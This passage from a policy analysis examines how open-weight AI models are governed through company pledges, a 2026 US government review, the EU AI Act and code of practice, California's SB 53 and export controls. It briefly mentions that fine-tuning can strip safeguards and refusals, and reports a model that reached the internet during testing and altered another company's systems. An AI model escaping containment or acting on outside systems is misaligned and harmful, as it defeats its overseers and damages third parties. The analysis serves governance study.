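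King and Lenox could reach a clear answer only because a law required companies in both groups to report the same information in the same way. AI has no comparable register. A useful one for open-weight models might record, for every major release, whether the developer tested a version without safeguards, what it found, and who checked the result. Researchers could then compare companies that signed a pledge with those that did not, without relying on what each company chose to disclose.

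The trade association behind Responsible Care began to require outside certification in the 2000s, which suggests that the industry had also come to see trust alone as insufficient.

### What pledges are good for

The main argument for pledges is that they can set norms that laws later copy. In 2023 a safety framework was an experiment by a few companies. At Seoul, 20 companies agreed they ought to have one, and California and the European Union have since built legal duties around such frameworks. Lawmakers could look at a dozen examples instead of inventing the idea themselves, and companies could not as easily call the requirement impossible when they or their competitors had already met it.

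Pledges are also quick to make and can apply across borders where laws cannot. Companies from the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates joined the Seoul pledge within a year of the first AI safety summit. A written pledge gives journalists, employees and researchers something definite to hold a company to. Mistral's lack of a framework, for example, breaks a commitment only because the company agreed to the Seoul deadline.

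Pledges may make a law seem less urgent. Wang and colleagues warn that signing one can make a company appear to be taking serious action when it has changed nothing. The White House presented its commitments as a temporary measure until regulation arrived, but it set up no way to monitor them. More than three years later, the United States still has no federal law that replaces them.

Laws based on company pledges can have the same faults. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the company decides what the framework says. A court can check whether a company kept a promise to withhold any model scoring above a stated limit, but it has much less to check if the company promised only "appropriate" measures. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to legal liability. Unless the law also sets minimum requirements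 for a framework's contents, a company's lawyers may find it safest to use the vague language that made the voluntary frameworks hard to enforce.

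## Government reviews and the EU code: voluntary rules with and without law behind them

The US government's 2026 review of new models and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are both voluntary. A company that stays out of the US review breaks no law, though it may anger a government that has other powers over it. Companies that refuse to sign the EU code must still comply with the EU's AI Act, and lose only a ready-made way to show that they do.

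### The American review

President Trump ordered the review on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order describes this process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
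3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare.

The order also states that nothing in this process authorises compulsory licensing.

Officials showed companies the detailed terms on 4 August but did not publish them, so the public knows only what people at the briefings told reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the terms cover only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, though officials did not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

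Nobody has published a list of participants. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended the August briefing, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), and Nvidia staff also took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI has separate testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. None of these five companies is known mainly for open-weight models.

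Companies may not feel free to refuse a government review. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that, after what happened to Anthropic, the review is "voluntary" in name only.

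That seems a fair description of the pressure on hosted models, although both episodes came before officials had finished the terms. The same pressure would work much less well on an open-weight developer once it had published its weights. Meta could not switch off Muse Spark Open the way Anthropic could switch off its models worldwide.

### Are open-weight models included?

In early August, the White House's AI vetting plan did not cover open models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios' sources agreed, and added that the policy's text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. The executive order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so officials could presumably include open ones without a new order.

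Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the 4 August briefing that they might expand the review to open-weight models. About a week later, WIRED reported that a White House official expected this to happen within months. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of the WIRED report, states that open models would be included once they matched the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6.

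No later report confirms that the scope has changed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the terms were still unpublished. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the choice of models as still unknown to the public. Some open-weight models may now meet the reported condition, since AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, but Moonshot would have to volunteer it for review.

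The secrecy is harder on open-weight developers than on the large companies that have seen the terms. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the text published. Fortune (2026) found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

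### Should they be?

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a developer should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it later makes a business decision to publish the weights. His best example is Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during security testing through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less rigorously just because more people could run it.

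One objection is that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless, because users can remove the safeguards the government has checked. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. They can, but the provider of a hosted model can watch for such attempts and cut off access. A better reply is that the government could do its own worst-case testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, instead of relying on the safeguards.

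A second objection is that including open models in a voluntary American review could delay American releases while Chinese ones went ahead. Such a review depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and an industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". An essay in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world towards Chinese models, though a 30-day review is much less restrictive than a shutdown.

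Officials see commercial arguments on both sides, according to 凤凰网科技. If only closed models can get government approval, businesses may avoid open models even when they are cheaper, which would discourage American companies from making open models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) notes that this matters to banks and payment firms choosing a supplier. But up to 30 days of testing could slow development.

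The case for inclusion looks stronger, provided the review covers only the most capable models. A thirty-day delay is minor compared with a decision that nobody can reverse. A hosted model would need another review before its developer released the weights, because the earlier review might not have covered fine-tuning. Small developers would need help with the secure facilities and detailed access logs.

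### The EU's exemption for open-source models

In the EU, legal duties came first. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has imposed them on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some duties unless their models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models' abilities are advanced enough to threaten serious harm across the EU.

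| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

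To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence fails this test if it bans commercial use or requires large companies to get separate permission. Llama's licence would therefore fail, because it requires separate permission for companies with more than 700 million users. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence should pass, but Muse Spark Open's limits on commercial use probably disqualify it.

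The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for language models is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens.

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the Llama model on most tests.

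Training compute is therefore a poor measure of danger, especially when developers train efficiently. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users, and a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. Until the Commission designates an efficiently trained open-weight model, its provider can need little more than a copyright policy and a training-data summary, even if the model is very capable.

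### What the code asks after release

Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories agree to write a safety framework, define how much risk they will accept, test each model and send the EU's AI Office a report on it. The chapter covers the same main dangers as many company frameworks: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

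Several of the EU code's measures suit open-weight models. Signatories' safeguards should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and the suggested measures include filtering training data and delaying the release of weights for download. Staged release is therefore one accepted way to reduce risk, though the code doesn't specify how long the delay should be.

Signatories must also keep looking for dangers after release. The suggested methods include user reports, rewards for finding flaws, and monitoring of public forums and code repositories. An open-weight developer can do all of these without seeing what people type into the model. It can also give outside researchers a version with few safeguards, as called for in the code for a model with systemic risk. Signatories must report serious incidents too, though an open-weight developer can report only those it hears about. The deadline for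 a first report ranges from two days for incidents that disrupt critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

The code's security rules require developers to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete the weights. A model is exempt if its abilities are inferior to those of a model already available for download. This exemption is sensible with respect to theft, since a thief would gain little, but each stronger open-weight release exempts more hosted models.

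### When a modified model gets a new provider

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version and take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this usually happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

This limit spares thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, but it is nearly useless against people who remove safeguards. The longest fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.055% as much text as the original training. For the same model, computing grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, so the run used about 1/600 of the computing needed to reach the one-third limit. It still restored some of the missing knowledge about biological threats, and removing refusals takes far less fine-tuning.

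Özcan and colleagues argue that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models whose safeguards people can remove after release. The EU's approach partly addresses this gap by requiring the original developer to consider such changes in advance, but only when the original model poses systemic risk. A person who uses a derivative to commit a crime is still subject to ordinary criminal law.

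### Who signed, and who refused

By August 2025 Mistral, IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha had signed the full code. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which publish the weights of some models, had also signed it. Mistral signed even though it had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

Meta refused to sign the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other leading Chinese developers were not among the signatories and gave no comparable public explanation.

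Companies that publish weights were on both sides, so openness does not explain these choices well. Companies that refuse the code still have the same legal duties. Meta has to show the Commission by other means that it complies with the law, for example by comparing its own practices with the code. The Commission has also warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information.

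Signing could still matter to the public because a signatory agrees to a known set of measures, while a company that refuses can choose its own and explain them privately to regulators. But even signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps reduce systemic risk. Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen.

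### What the Commission can enforce

For the first year, the Commission could not fine companies for ignoring their duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

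Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cutoff.

Recalling an open-weight model achieves little, since the provider cannot retrieve copies. The threat of a fine is more useful because it gives a developer a reason to test the model properly before publishing it. That threat works best on a company with European income to lose, such as Meta, and is much less effective on a developer that earns little in Europe and gives its weights away under the MIT License.

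### Did legal deadlines change what companies did?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers must usually report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

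SB 53 also limits one comparison that open-weight developers often make, between what their models provide and what is already public. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly capable AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a web search, but not a rival's open-weight model, so successive model releases don't widen the exclusion.

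From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It is too early to see its effects on releases. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The clearest response to a legal deadline came from a developer of hosted models. In December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework written for that law. The evidence from companies that publish weights is more mixed:

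| Deadline | What happened near it | How strong the link is |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties begin, 2 August 2025 | xAI published its final framework later that month | Plausible, as xAI had just signed the safety chapter, but the Grok 4 launch was also recent |
| SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | Meta replaced its framework on 7 April | Weak, as Meta launched Muse Spark the next day |
| EU enforcement begins, 2 August 2026 | Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights that month, and published general guidance in November | Very weak, as Z.ai gave its own safety reasons for the delay |

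In its new framework, Meta promised a report on each frontier model in connection with its release, which is close to what SB 53 requires. The law may have influenced the framework's contents more than its publication date. But xAI's final framework omitted the hacking limits that Grok 4 had exceeded, which suggests that a deadline can lead a company to publish a framework without making it stricter.

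The voluntary Seoul deadline seems to have produced more new frameworks from open-weight developers than either law has so far. But most of the large companies already had a framework when the laws took effect and could keep or revise it, so the difference doesn't show that pledges work better than laws. A law's main effect may be to stop these companies from abandoning their frameworks. SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds probably exclude most of the open-weight developers that missed the Seoul deadline.

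European law may also have affected who was allowed to use a model. Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not license it to people or companies based in the EU. Meta had attributed a similar restriction in 2024 to European regulation, which it called unpredictable, though its dispute with regulators was mainly about personal data. The Llama 4 restriction limited Meta's legal exposure but did not make the model safer, since the weights were just as easy to copy.

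### Foreign developers and export controls

The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based, but a Chinese developer with no European office or customers can ignore a fine more easily than Meta can. If its model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the developer also does not have to appoint a European representative for regulators to contact. California's law has the same enforcement problem, and its thresholds exclude smaller foreign developers.

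Export controls are laws that require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. They can be much stricter than a voluntary review, as Anthropic found in June. But American export rules generally do not cover public information. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of some closed models but not on published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the Trump administration dropped the rule that May and promised a replacement.

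A government could instead require an American company to get a licence before publishing weights. Another Just Security essay argues that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the model, which would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. A licence requirement would also not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights. It might be justified for a model with an exceptional ability that no foreign rival had, but hard to justify for one that only matched Kimi or GLM.

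Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions on Chinese models are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour, rather than sanctions, to help American open-weight developers compete with Chinese laboratories.

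Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, because a government can stop a shipment before anyone uses the chips to train a model. However, chip controls make every model more expensive to train and give developers no particular reason to make their next one safer.

Governments could also regulate the companies that host models. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a safety review, and points out that Hugging Face and the large cloud providers are subject to American law. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that do not work, but it also focuses on the firms that provide access to models. Rules for these firms would cover Chinese models that American customers use through them, which neither the voluntary review nor a licence for American developers would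 do. The rules would not cover copies on people's own computers.
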